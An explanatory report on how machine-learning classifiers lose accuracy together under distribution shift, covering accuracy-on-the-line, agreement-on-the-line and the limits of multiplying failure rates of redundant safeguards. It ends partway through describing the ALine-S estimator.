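# How machine-learning models lose accuracy together under distribution shift, and what it means for redundant safeguards

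## What are distribution shift, redundancy and independent failure?

Distribution shift is the difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it is used on. It is a common reason why a model that did well in testing does worse in use. Redundancy, a much older idea from engineering, means installing several safeguards where one might do, so that an accident can happen only if all of them fail. The two subjects meet when the safeguards are themselves machine-learning models. Anyone who stacks safeguards will want to multiply their failure probabilities, because the product is very small, but the multiplication is sound only if the safeguards fail independently. Researchers have found that models of very different designs usually lose accuracy together when the data shift, by amounts that their scores on familiar data predict well. Some definitions are needed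 to work out how far this finding undermines the multiplication.

### Classifiers and shifted data

A classifier takes an input, such as a chest X-ray, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers mostly match the correct labels on a large set of examples, called the training data. Developers then test the classifier on labelled examples they kept out of training. The share it labels correctly is the test accuracy, and the rest is the error rate.

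The held-back examples normally come from the same source as the training data. New examples from that source are in-distribution (ID) data, and examples from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on its own X-rays, tests it on X-rays it held back, and measures 95% accuracy. A second hospital buys the classifier, but uses a different make of scanner, treats older patients, and orders X-rays for different reasons. The 95% was measured on the first hospital's X-rays, so it may not hold at the second. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) states that a small test error certifies performance only on new samples from exactly the distribution that supplied the training set.

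The loss of accuracy can be large. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. In one, a classifier has to decide whether a microscope image of a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. Accuracy averaged 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Guessing would have scored 50%. Earlier work on similar slides suggests that much of the variation between hospitals comes from differences in how laboratories stain tissue, which are unrelated to cancer.

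Koh and colleagues chose datasets that showed large drops in accuracy and left out others that did not, so the benchmark doesn't show how often shift does harm. A lower score at the new site may also mean only that the new inputs are harder. For example, some regions plant wheat more densely, and densely packed wheat heads are harder for any model to pick out, wherever its training data came from. To separate this effect from the shift, they trained a second model, where they could, on a mixture of old and new data and tested it on the new data alone. For satellite photographs, such a model reached 48.6% accuracy in its worst region, compared with 32.3% for a model trained without the newer images, so the shift accounts for a good part of that gap. The tumour figures come from a simpler comparison between old and new sites, which cannot separate the two causes.

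Distribution shift does not always lower every measure of performance. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. In Hanoi, both networks were better at ranking sick patients above healthy ones than they had been at the original hospital, perhaps because the Vietnamese labels were cleaner. At Stanford, one network flagged 0.8% of the patients with fluid in the lungs, down from 42.4% at the original hospital. It still ranked those patients well, but the cut-off score for flagging patients had been tuned at the original hospital and did not suit Stanford.

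### Accuracy and agreement

Accuracy measures how many answers are right but doesn't show which ones. For example, three classifiers might each name the animal in the same ten photographs from a wildlife camera. A cross marks a wrong label.

| Photo | Animal | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | deer | deer | deer | deer |
| 2 | fox | fox | fox | fox |
| 3 | boar | deer ✗ | boar | deer ✗ |
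| 4 | deer | deer | deer | deer |
| 5 | fox | fox | deer ✗ | fox |
| 6 | deer | deer | deer | deer |
| 7 | boar | fox ✗ | boar | deer ✗ |
| 8 | fox | fox | fox | fox |
| 9 | deer | deer | boar ✗ | deer |
| 10 | boar | boar | boar | boar |

A and B are never wrong on the same photograph, while A and C are wrong on the same two. Accuracy doesn't show this difference, because all three score 80%.

Agreement is the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, right or wrong. A and B agree on six photographs out of ten, and A and C on nine. A and C disagree only on photo 7, where both are wrong but give different answers. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) stress in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that agreement is practical to measure because it requires no labels. Computing accuracy at the second hospital requires somebody to establish the true diagnosis for every X-ray, while computing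 agreement only requires running both classifiers and comparing their answers.

High agreement doesn't necessarily mean that classifiers make the same mistakes, though. Two classifiers that are each right 99% of the time must agree on at least 98% of inputs. If there are only two possible labels, their agreement can range from 98%, if they are never wrong together, to 100%, if they are wrong on exactly the same inputs. Independent errors would give 98.02%.

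### The probit scale

Miller and colleagues compared the ID and OOD accuracy of more than 3,000 trained models by plotting both on a stretched axis, the probit scale. To find the probit of an accuracy, take the point on a standard bell curve where the share of the area to the left equals that accuracy, and measure its distance from the middle in standard deviations. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 95% about 1.64 and 99% about 2.33. Accuracies below 50% become negative, so 16% becomes about −1. The values for 0% and 100% are negative and positive infinity. The transformation is written Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

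Accuracies are stretched because a straight line eventually goes below 0% or above 100%, which accuracy cannot do. If models with 80% ID accuracy score 60% on shifted data and models with 90% score 75%, a straight line through those two points predicts −15% for a model with 30% ID accuracy. A straight-line trend in raw accuracy therefore has to bend or stop somewhere, but on the probit scale it can continue indefinitely. Miller and colleagues found that their trends were much closer to straight lines on the probit scale. A similar transformation, the logit, worked equally well for them. Baek and colleagues also apply the probit to agreement, so that accuracy and agreement can share one plot.

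The scale also changes which losses count as equal. On the tumour slides, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 70.3%, which is a drop of about 0.96 on this scale, from 1.49 to 0.53. A hypothetical classifier that started at 99% and dropped by the same 0.96 would end at about 91%. It would lose only 8 percentage points, compared with 23 for the real classifiers, but its error rate would rise almost ninefold, from 1% to almost 9%, while theirs rose a little more than fourfold. For a safeguard, the proportional rise in error rate is usually what matters.

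### Redundancy and the multiplication rule

In this report, several classifiers are redundant if the system fails only when all of them fail on the same input (a joint failure). *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) uses this definition for self-driving cars, where the car detects a pedestrian if at least one of its networks does. A majority vote among three networks doesn't meet this definition, because two failures are enough to make the system fail. Accepting a detection from any one network leads to more false alarms as the number of networks grows.

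If a safeguard exists to catch something dangerous, the failure that counts is a miss, and overall accuracy can be a poor guide to misses. *NeuroPlast*, a study of medical image classifiers, describes two classifiers that lost similar amounts of accuracy, though only one became much worse at catching disease. A chest X-ray classifier dropped from 97.9% accuracy to 79.5% on images from outside its original group of patients, but it still caught 99.4% of the pneumonia cases because nearly all its errors there were false alarms. A skin-lesion classifier dropped from 81.7% accuracy to 65.2%, and the share of melanomas it caught fell from 45.2% to 18.6%.

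Suppose two safeguards each fail on one input in 100. By the multiplication rule, their joint failure rate is 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000. Out of 10,000 inputs, the first safeguard fails on 100. If the second fails on one in 100 of those, just as it does on all other inputs, one input gets past both. Adding safeguards lowers the joint failure rate very quickly. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques for AI systems, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion.

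The rule is appealing partly because it reduces testing. Under the formula that Gottschalk and colleagues use, it takes about 30,000 test inputs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 inputs. Showing that each of two safeguards fails less than once in 100 inputs takes about 370 inputs per safeguard, again without a failure. If the two failure rates can be multiplied, these much smaller tests support the same claim as the 30,000-input test.

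### What independence requires

The counting argument assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the probability that the other fails. The second safeguard must therefore fail at its usual rate even on the inputs where the first failed.

Independence is a demanding condition, and testing each safeguard separately cannot establish it. A second safeguard might fail on 50 of the 100 inputs that the first one missed and on 50 of the other 9,900. Its error rate would still be one in 100, so testing it alone would reveal nothing unusual, but the two would fail together on 50 inputs instead of the one expected under independence. Given only the two separate rates, joint failure could happen anywhere from never to once in 100 inputs. Dung and Mai make the same point about their ten techniques. If each fails exactly when the others do, the chance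 of total failure stays at one in ten, and nine of the ten add no protection.

Error correlation measures where between these cases a pair of classifiers lies. It is the Pearson correlation, the standard statistical measure of association, between the event "model 1 is wrong" and the event "model 2 is wrong". In words: take how often both are wrong, subtract how often both would be wrong if their errors were independent, and divide by a factor that keeps the result between −1 and 1. With error rates p₁ and p₂,

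error correlation = (share of inputs on which both are wrong − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

The error correlation is 0 for independent errors, 1 when two models fail on exactly the same inputs, and negative when each tends to be right where the other is wrong. In the table of photographs, it is 1 for A and C and −0.25 for A and B. For the pair of safeguards that fail together on 50 inputs in 10,000, it is about 0.5. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) builds on the same coefficient and gives the basic reason to expect values above zero, which is that similar models tend to make similar errors on the same input.

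If two classifiers' errors are uncorrelated, they are also independent, but three or more classifiers can have uncorrelated errors in every pair without being independent as a group. For example, if the inputs fall into four equal groups, one classifier might fail on groups 1 and 2, another on groups 1 and 3, and a third on groups 1 and 4. Each fails on half the inputs, and any two fail together on a quarter, which matches the product of their failure rates. But all three fail together on group 1, a quarter of the inputs, while the product of the three rates is an eighth. Checking each pair is therefore not enough to justify multiplying the failure rates of three or more safeguards.

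Engineers outside machine learning have long known that redundant parts can fail together, which they call common-cause failure. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, counts such failures among the significant reasons why safety systems in power plants are unavailable when needed, since one cause can disable all the duplicates at once. *Technical Note*, an article in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, reports that they have occurred in virtually all complex technologies that use redundancy for reliability. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes layered safeguards for generative AI, applies the same concern to learned components. It calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact" and says that layers with the same training data or underlying model fail together.

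Distribution shift looks like a good candidate for a common cause. It reaches every classifier in the system at once, and the one-in-100 figures used in the multiplication rule usually come from ID tests done before the shift. But "losing accuracy together" can mean either that each classifier's error rate rises when the data change or that the classifiers go wrong on the same inputs, as A and C did with the boars. Accuracy figures reflect only the first, while a joint failure rate depends on both.

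## How closely does accuracy on shifted data follow accuracy on familiar data?

Image classifiers' accuracy on shifted data often follows their accuracy on familiar data very closely. On many shifts, once researchers have tested a range of classifiers, they can use another classifier's accuracy on familiar data to predict its accuracy on the shifted data to within one or two percentage points. By 2018, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same few public test sets for almost ten years, and many suspected that the published scores had come to reflect the quirks of those images. They found the link between the two accuracies while checking this suspicion.

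### Re-created test sets

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. The photographs came from Tiny Images, a much larger collection sorted by search keyword. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) repeated the original procedure to collect about 2,000 new test photographs from Tiny Images, now known as CIFAR-10.1.

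The researchers traced every CIFAR-10 photograph to its keyword and matched the keyword proportions in the new set. The mix of images within a class can be unexpected (the most common keyword in the airplane class is "stealth bomber"), so a careless selection could easily have changed the task. One researcher took the role of the original student labellers and picked about 9,000 candidates, and another removed the unclear ones. They also removed near-copies of existing CIFAR-10 images, and ran no classifier on the new images until they had finished collecting them.

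All 30 classifiers tested were less accurate on the new photographs. VGG and ResNet, two widely used families of neural network, dropped from about 93% to about 85%, and the most accurate model dropped from 97.1% to 93.0%.

A year later, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested more models and repeated the exercise for ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of photograph. They gathered new images from a similar upload period on Flickr, the photo-sharing site used for the original, and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed the right object. These 10,000 photographs form ImageNet-V2. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet-V2 and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.1.

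The models kept almost exactly the same order on the new images, and the better ones generally lost less accuracy. This suggests that tuning to the old test images did not cause these drops. If it had, the newest models, which came after the most tuning, should have done little better than older ones on the new images. The table gives some of Recht and colleagues' 2019 results.

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
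|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

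Random features and Fisher vectors, which were used before neural networks dominated image recognition, also kept their places in the rankings. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test came with about 1.7 extra points on CIFAR-10.1 and 1.1 on ImageNet-V2. Recht and colleagues concluded that tuning to the test images probably did not cause the drops, although they could not rule out a form of tuning that produces the same drop in every model. The drops were also too large to be explained by chance, which should rarely change a score by more than one point on a test of 10,000 images.

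They suspected that the drop came mainly from how people chose the images. They recorded the share of workers who had selected each candidate photograph, then built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool. In ImageNet-V2 this share averaged 0.73, close to the 0.71 they measured for the original images, and accuracy was on average 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. In a second set the share averaged 0.85, and accuracy was only 3.2 points lower. In the third, which used the most frequently selected images, the share averaged 0.93 and accuracy was 2.1 points higher. Changing how images were selected therefore shifted accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the full range among neural networks developed after AlexNet. On all three test sets, the models still fell close to a straight line when their new accuracy was plotted against their original accuracy.

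Shifts like these are hard to notice. People did about equally well on the old and new CIFAR-10 images that classifiers most often got wrong. For ImageNet-V2, *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) reports tests with a much newer network, DINOv3, in which no method was much better than chance at detecting that the images came from a different source. A monitor for unusual inputs would probably give little warning of such a shift, even though it lowered the accuracy of 2019 models by more than ten points.

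### More models and more shifts

A re-created test set is a mild and rather artificial kind of shift. Nearly all the models in these experiments were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters, so their ranking might have stayed steady because they shared a design. Miller and colleagues tested a wider range of both shifts and models.

The researchers independently trained many models on the same ID source, varying the design, the amount of training data, the random starting point and the training algorithm. They tested every model on held-back examples from that source and on examples from a shifted source. They then plotted each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis, both on the probit scale. If the two accuracies were only weakly related, the points would form a cloud.

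Some of the more than 3,000 trained models were very simple, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the training images most similar to a new one. Others were random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees, and logistic regression models, which add up weighted pixel values. The neural networks included convolutional networks of many designs and vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. Some of the networks had learned from unlabelled images before training on labelled ones.

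The next table summarises the fits. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy across models that the straight line accounts for, so an R² of 1 would mean every point lies exactly on the line.

| Training source | Shifted source | What changed | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Re-created test set | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | Second re-creation, with different annotators | 0.997 | 1,060 |
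| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Photographs from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Photographs from ImageNet | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C (fog) | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C (brightness) | Altered brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Re-created test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects | YCB-Objects, new scenes | Lighting and surface textures | 0.975 | 39 |
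| FMoW satellite images | Later satellite images | Years, and the worst-scoring region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam animal photographs | Other camera traps | Location, angle and background | 0.881 or 0.536 | 66 or 63 |

The satellite result is stronger evidence than the results on the re-created test sets, because it resembles a change that a system would meet in use. The models learned to recognise land use from images taken between 2002 and 2013, and were tested on images from 2016 to 2018 in the region where they did worst, usually Africa. In the YCB-Objects task, the models had to estimate an object's position and orientation instead of naming it.

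The wildlife fits are much looser. The higher value is for models first trained on ImageNet, and the lower one is for models trained only on the wildlife photographs. Some of the scatter may be measurement noise, because the score weights every species equally and many species appear in ten or fewer test photographs. But an R² of 0.536 leaves almost half the variation unexplained, so it is hard to call the trend precise. On the tumour slides and some kinds of image noise, the linear relationship does not hold at all.

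Where OOD accuracy follows ID accuracy along a line, a developer's ordinary choices mostly determine how far along it a model ends up. Miller and colleagues varied the size of models and the settings of the training algorithm, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained others on random samples of between 1% and 80% of CIFAR-10. In all three experiments, the models stayed on the same line as the fully trained models, with an R² of 0.99. A half-trained network and a fully trained but simpler model with the same ID accuracy should therefore have about the same OOD accuracy. More training data of the same kind raises both accuracies, but it doesn't raise OOD accuracy above the line.

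Training methods meant to make models more robust have often not helped. Recht and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand deliberate tampering with its inputs, and it was almost exactly on the same line as the other models. Miller and colleagues cite earlier work in which a range of such methods did no better than ordinary training when the models were tested on ImageNet-V2 or the satellite images. They argue that developers who claim a method makes models more robust should show that it raises them above the line. The height above the line is called effective robustness.

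An R² of 0.99 can overstate how precisely the line predicts a single model's accuracy. Because the models in these plots range from very poor to excellent, an error of one or two percentage points hardly lowers R². Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for shifts such as the one from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, the line predicts OOD accuracy to within one percentage point for any model trained in the ordinary way on data from the ID source alone. They describe their experiments as evidence for this, not proof. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) derives an approximate line from the similarity of the models' answers, provided that the shift is not too large.

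### Converting one accuracy into the other

Baek and colleagues fitted the line for CIFAR-10.1 again, using neural networks from the same collection of models, and published its slope and intercept:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = 0.842 × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) − 0.216.

An ID accuracy of 90% has a probit of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.842 gives 1.08, and subtracting 0.216 leaves about 0.86, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 80.6% on CIFAR-10.1. The other rows below show the same calculation for two better classifiers. All of these figures are worked examples, not measurements.

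| ID accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | ID error rate | Predicted OOD error rate | Error grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80.6% | 10% | 19.4% | 1.9 |
| 95% | 87.9% | 5% | 12.1% | 2.4 |
| 99% | 95.9% | 1% | 4.1% | 4.1 |

As in the earlier tumour-slide example, the best classifier loses the fewest percentage points of accuracy but has the largest proportional rise in errors. A designer therefore cannot allow for the shift by multiplying every error rate by the same factor.

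If the two safeguards that each fail on one input in 100 both behaved like classifiers on this line, each would fail on about one shifted input in 25. Even if their failures were independent, both would fail on about one shifted input in 600, instead of one in 10,000.

Real measurements show a similar rise. In their 2018 experiment, Recht and colleagues found that error rates grew by factors of 1.7 to 2.3 for the simpler networks and by about 3 for some of the best. The most accurate CIFAR-10 model in their 2019 results had an ID accuracy of 98.4%. The formula predicts 94.4% accuracy for it on the shifted data, and it scored 95.5%. The difference is only about one point, but it lowers the growth in the error rate from a factor of 3.5 to 2.8.

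Safeguards need low error rates, and small errors in predicted accuracy matter more when error rates are low. For a classifier with 99.9% ID accuracy, the formula gives 99.1% on CIFAR-10.1, an error rate of about 0.9%. Even if the formula stayed within the conjectured tolerance of one percentage point at such high accuracy, the true error rate could be anywhere from zero to almost 2%. Such a classifier would also make only about ten errors on the 10,000 original test images and about 17 on the 2,000 new ones, too few to check the formula precisely. Extending the line to error rates of one in 1,000 or lower on this evidence would be unwise.

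Each shift also has its own line. For CIFAR-10.2, which other researchers re-created from Tiny Images using nearly the same method, Baek and colleagues report a slope of 0.768 and an intercept of −0.287. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy would score about 75.7% on CIFAR-10.2, compared with 80.6% on CIFAR-10.1. A hospital therefore can't predict how much accuracy its classifier will lose on a new scanner just from knowing that a line exists. It also needs the new scanner's slope and intercept, and the direct way to find them is to test several models on labelled X-rays from that scanner.

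### What older theory allowed

Before these experiments, the usual theoretical treatment of the problem came from domain adaptation, the study of how to carry a model from one data source to another. Its results mostly take the form of a bound:

|ID accuracy − OOD accuracy| ≤ distance between the two sources.

Total variation, one way to define the distance, is the largest difference between the two sources in the probability of any one event. If this distance is 0.15, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy must score between 75% and 100% on the new source. A classifier with 85% ID accuracy must score between 70% and 100%, so it might easily outscore the first.

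A bound of this kind gives a precise prediction only when the distance is close to zero, and it then predicts that accuracy will hardly change. Miller and colleagues point out that their results don't fit this, because OOD accuracy was highly predictable even though it was well below ID accuracy. However, the bound is a theorem that holds for every classifier and shift that meets its assumptions, while the line is a pattern in experiments, with known exceptions, and isn't guaranteed to hold for an untested shift.

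### Language models on rewritten benchmarks

Miller and colleagues mention similar linear trends in language processing, object detection and magnetic resonance imaging. Tests on more recent language models support a weaker version of the pattern. When researchers mildly reword the questions, the better models usually stay ahead, but how much accuracy each model loses is far harder to predict than it was for the image classifiers.

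The closest counterpart to CIFAR-10.1 is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new arithmetic problems written to resemble GSM8K, a public benchmark of grade-school mathematics. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that the worst models scored 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The gap tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate GSM8K problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the benchmark. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that frontier models showed little or no gap, and that memorisation is only one possible cause. The new problems might also be harder, despite their writers' efforts to match the originals.

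If memorisation is part of the cause, fitting a line between familiar and shifted accuracy becomes harder. Memorisation raises some models' familiar scores more than others', so two equally able models can score differently on familiar data. Recht and colleagues saw no sign of this effect in image classifiers, whose training and test sets were separate and well documented. Developers of language models gather text from much of the web, so it is often unclear whether a benchmark question counts as ID data.

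Rewording existing questions has less effect on the ranking of models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares 34 models on paraphrased versions of six benchmarks and finds that accuracy changes but the ranking stays largely the same. *Brittlebench* (2026) measures the similarity between rankings with the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. When the prompts contained no worked examples, the correlation was 0.91 after the spacing around punctuation was changed and 0.80 after common words such as "the" were removed. With worked examples, the correlations rose to 0.96 and 0.93.

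Models can keep the same ranking while losing very different amounts of accuracy, so a preserved ranking is much weaker evidence than a linear relationship. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), heavy edits to French questions lowered six models' accuracy by between 0.6 and 1.8 points, and the larger models lost less, much as the image results would suggest. But *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) found far more uneven losses when prompts were changed at random. GPT-5-nano lost about 7% of its original accuracy, Gemini-2.5-Flash 22%, and Gemma-2-2B about 36%. Gemini-2.5-Flash's loss was roughly twice that of an open Qwen model with only seven billion parameters.

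The way developers train a language model also seems to affect how much accuracy it loses. *LANTERN* (2026) finds that models with additional training in following instructions lose less accuracy on altered questions than the base models they came from, and that size alone does not prevent the loss. The instruction-trained models were also more accurate, so some of this difference may reflect the tendency of better models to lose less. Separating the two effects would require comparing models with equal accuracy on the original questions.

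Evidence also comes from an earlier stage of model development. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) measures how well models predict an unfamiliar kind of text, computer code. The models' prediction error on familiar text predicted their performance on code better than several measures of their internal structure did. Some researchers now take this link as given. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), which compares language models' scores across several shifted test sets, calls familiar performance a "trivial (and arguably uninteresting)" source of correlation between those scores and removes it statistically before looking for any remaining correlation.

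Harder changes can eliminate a model's lead, however. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tests four models, none of them current, on questions altered at five levels of severity. Through the first four levels, accuracy fell gently and the models kept the same ranking. The fifth level included questions with impossible premises, on which every model failed almost completely. GPT-4o-mini had started at 89% accuracy and Phi-4-mini at 72%, but both scored 41% at the fifth level.

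## Does agreement between models follow the same line?

On most shifts where accuracy on the line holds, the agreement between pairs of neural networks also follows a straight line, which nearly coincides with the accuracy line. Measuring agreement, unlike measuring accuracy, requires no labels, so the second hospital could use it to estimate how accurate several classifiers are on its own X-rays.

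### Three properties

Baek and colleagues examined more than 20 shifts and hundreds of networks, most of them from the collection that Miller and colleagues had assembled. They plotted each network's ID accuracy against its OOD accuracy, and each pair's ID agreement against its OOD agreement, all on the probit scale. They report three properties:

- Where the accuracies lie close to a straight line (an R² of at least 0.95), the agreements do too.
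- Where both lie close to a line, the two lines have almost the same slope and intercept.
- Where the accuracies are only weakly related (an R² of 0.75 or less), the agreements are too.

These thresholds serve only to sort the paper's eight main shifts into strong and weak. Across the full set of shifts, the two lines gradually move closer together as the fit improves.

The table gives their fits. The last column uses each line to calculate the OOD accuracy of a hypothetical classifier with 90% ID accuracy.

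| Shift | Accuracy line (slope, intercept) | Agreement line (slope, intercept) | R² (accuracy, agreement) | OOD accuracy at 90% ID (accuracy line, agreement line) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, −0.216 | 0.857, −0.205 | 0.999, 0.997 | 80.6%, 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.839, −0.226 | 0.999, 0.996 | 75.7%, 80.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.972, −0.274 | 0.997, 0.993 | 81.7%, 83.4% |
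| CIFAR-10-C (fog) | 0.834, −0.228 | 0.870, −0.239 | 0.995, 0.996 | 80.0%, 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C (snow) | 0.762, −0.289 | 0.766, −0.266 | 0.974, 0.974 | 75.4%, 76.3% |
| Satellite images | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.954, −0.121 | 0.998, 0.995 | 85.5%, 86.5% |
| Tumour slides | 0.373, 0.046 | 0.381, 0.075 | 0.263, 0.226 | no usable line |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.700, −0.037 | 0.411, −0.094 | 0.738, 0.424 | no usable line |

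To test whether the slopes really differ, Baek and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of ten models for each of the first six shifts and fitted both lines to every subset. On five of the shifts, the middle 95% of the slope differences included zero. On CIFAR-10.2, they ran from −0.120 to −0.030, so the agreement line there is steeper by more than chance would explain. In the example, the mismatch amounts to 4.5 percentage points.

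On all six shifts, the agreement line gives the higher figure, usually by about one point. An estimate based on agreement therefore tends to slightly overestimate accuracy at this level, and for a safeguard it would be safer to underestimate it.

### Why accuracy on the line does not guarantee it

Two networks that are each right on 90% of familiar images may agree on between 80% and 100% of them. On CIFAR-10.1, each would be right on about 80.6%, and they could agree on between 61% and 100%. Their accuracies would sit on the accuracy line however often they agreed. Agreement follows the same line only if the networks also start to disagree at a particular rate, which their accuracies do not determine.

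Baek and colleagues found that pairs of poor networks also lie on the line, so high accuracy alone does not explain why the agreement and accuracy lines match. Near-perfect networks would produce matching lines automatically, because agreement with a perfect classifier is the same as accuracy.

Models other than neural networks do not show this match between the accuracy and agreement lines. On foggy CIFAR-10 images, random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers, linear models and kernel support vector machines (which classify an input by its similarity to selected training examples) all had accuracies on the same line as the networks. Agreement between two models of the same kind often followed a straight line too, but with a different slope or intercept. For random-feature models, the slope of the agreement line was close to that of the accuracy line on some shifts, including CIFAR-10.2.

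Baek and colleagues do not know why the two lines coincide for neural networks in particular. Agreement can follow a straight line whenever it falls in a regular way, but the lines coincide only if it falls by as much as accuracy does. Whether it does depends on how varied a model family's mistakes become on shifted data, and there is no obvious reason for the mistakes of two random forests to vary in the same way as those of two neural networks.

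### Two training runs of one recipe

Researchers had already found a simpler link between agreement and accuracy. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks with the same design, data and settings, changing only the random starting point or the order of the training examples. The share of test inputs on which the two networks disagreed was close to either network's error rate. Nakkiran and Bansal had reported the same in 2020 for networks trained on separate data. Sharing a training set changed the disagreement rate only slightly, though one would expect it to make the networks disagree much less.

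If two networks each misclassify 10% of inputs, they could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of inputs. In practice they disagree on about 10%, which in a task with two labels means each network shares half its errors with the other.

Disagreement between networks only approximately equals their error rate. For networks trained on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from different starting points, the average error rate was 33.7% and the average disagreement was 30.7%. When the training images also differed, the error rate was 33.6% and the disagreement was 34.8%. With a shared training set, the error rate was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement, so disagreement tends to understate the error.

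Jiang and colleagues prove that the equality holds, on average over training runs, if the networks are well calibrated as a group. Suppose we train many networks with the same recipe and count their votes on each X-ray. The group is calibrated if, among the X-rays on which 70% of the networks vote for pneumonia, 70% of the patients have it, and likewise for every other vote share.

On those X-rays, two networks picked at random disagree with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Of the patients, 70% have pneumonia, and 30% of the networks miss it. The other 30% of patients don't have it, but 70% of the networks report it, so the chance that a random network is wrong is also 0.42. The same calculation works for every vote share, so disagreement equals error over the whole test set. In effect, the true label behaves like one more network's vote. The proof concerns averages over many runs,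 though, and does not explain why a single pair of networks is usually enough.

The theorem also covers shifted data, as long as the group stays calibrated on it. Jiang and colleagues tried this on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They trained networks on one style and tested them on the others. For networks first trained on ImageNet, the equality held approximately in nine of the twelve combinations. It failed when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons, and between photographs and sketches in both directions.

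Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Checking whether the networks are calibrated on the new data takes labels, and with labels one can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues concede this in their caveats. Assuming that calibration carries over from familiar data does not work either. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration was worse on the shifted images of CINIC-10 than on CIFAR-10. Within both test sets, it also got worse as disagreement rose, which is where a warning would be most useful.

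But the same experiment gave the equality some support, because the gap between error and disagreement levelled off as disagreement rose. The equality therefore seems to hold up better than the explanation Jiang and colleagues gave for it.

Agreement can follow the line without equaling average accuracy. Baek and colleagues also paired networks of different designs, and snapshots saved at different points of a single training run. For most of the pairs in their collection, agreement did not equal average accuracy on either familiar or shifted data, but it still followed the line, which the calibration theorem cannot explain.

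### Estimating accuracy without labels

Baek and colleagues turned the matching lines into an estimator, ALine-S. It needs labelled data from the familiar source, unlabelled data from the new source, and several networks trained for the same task. It works as follows:

1. Run every network on both sets of data.
2. For each pair of networks, calculate the agreement on each set and convert both figures to probits.
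3. Fit a straight line through the pairs, which gives a slope and an intercept. If the points scatter widely, stop, because the accuracies are probably not on a line either.
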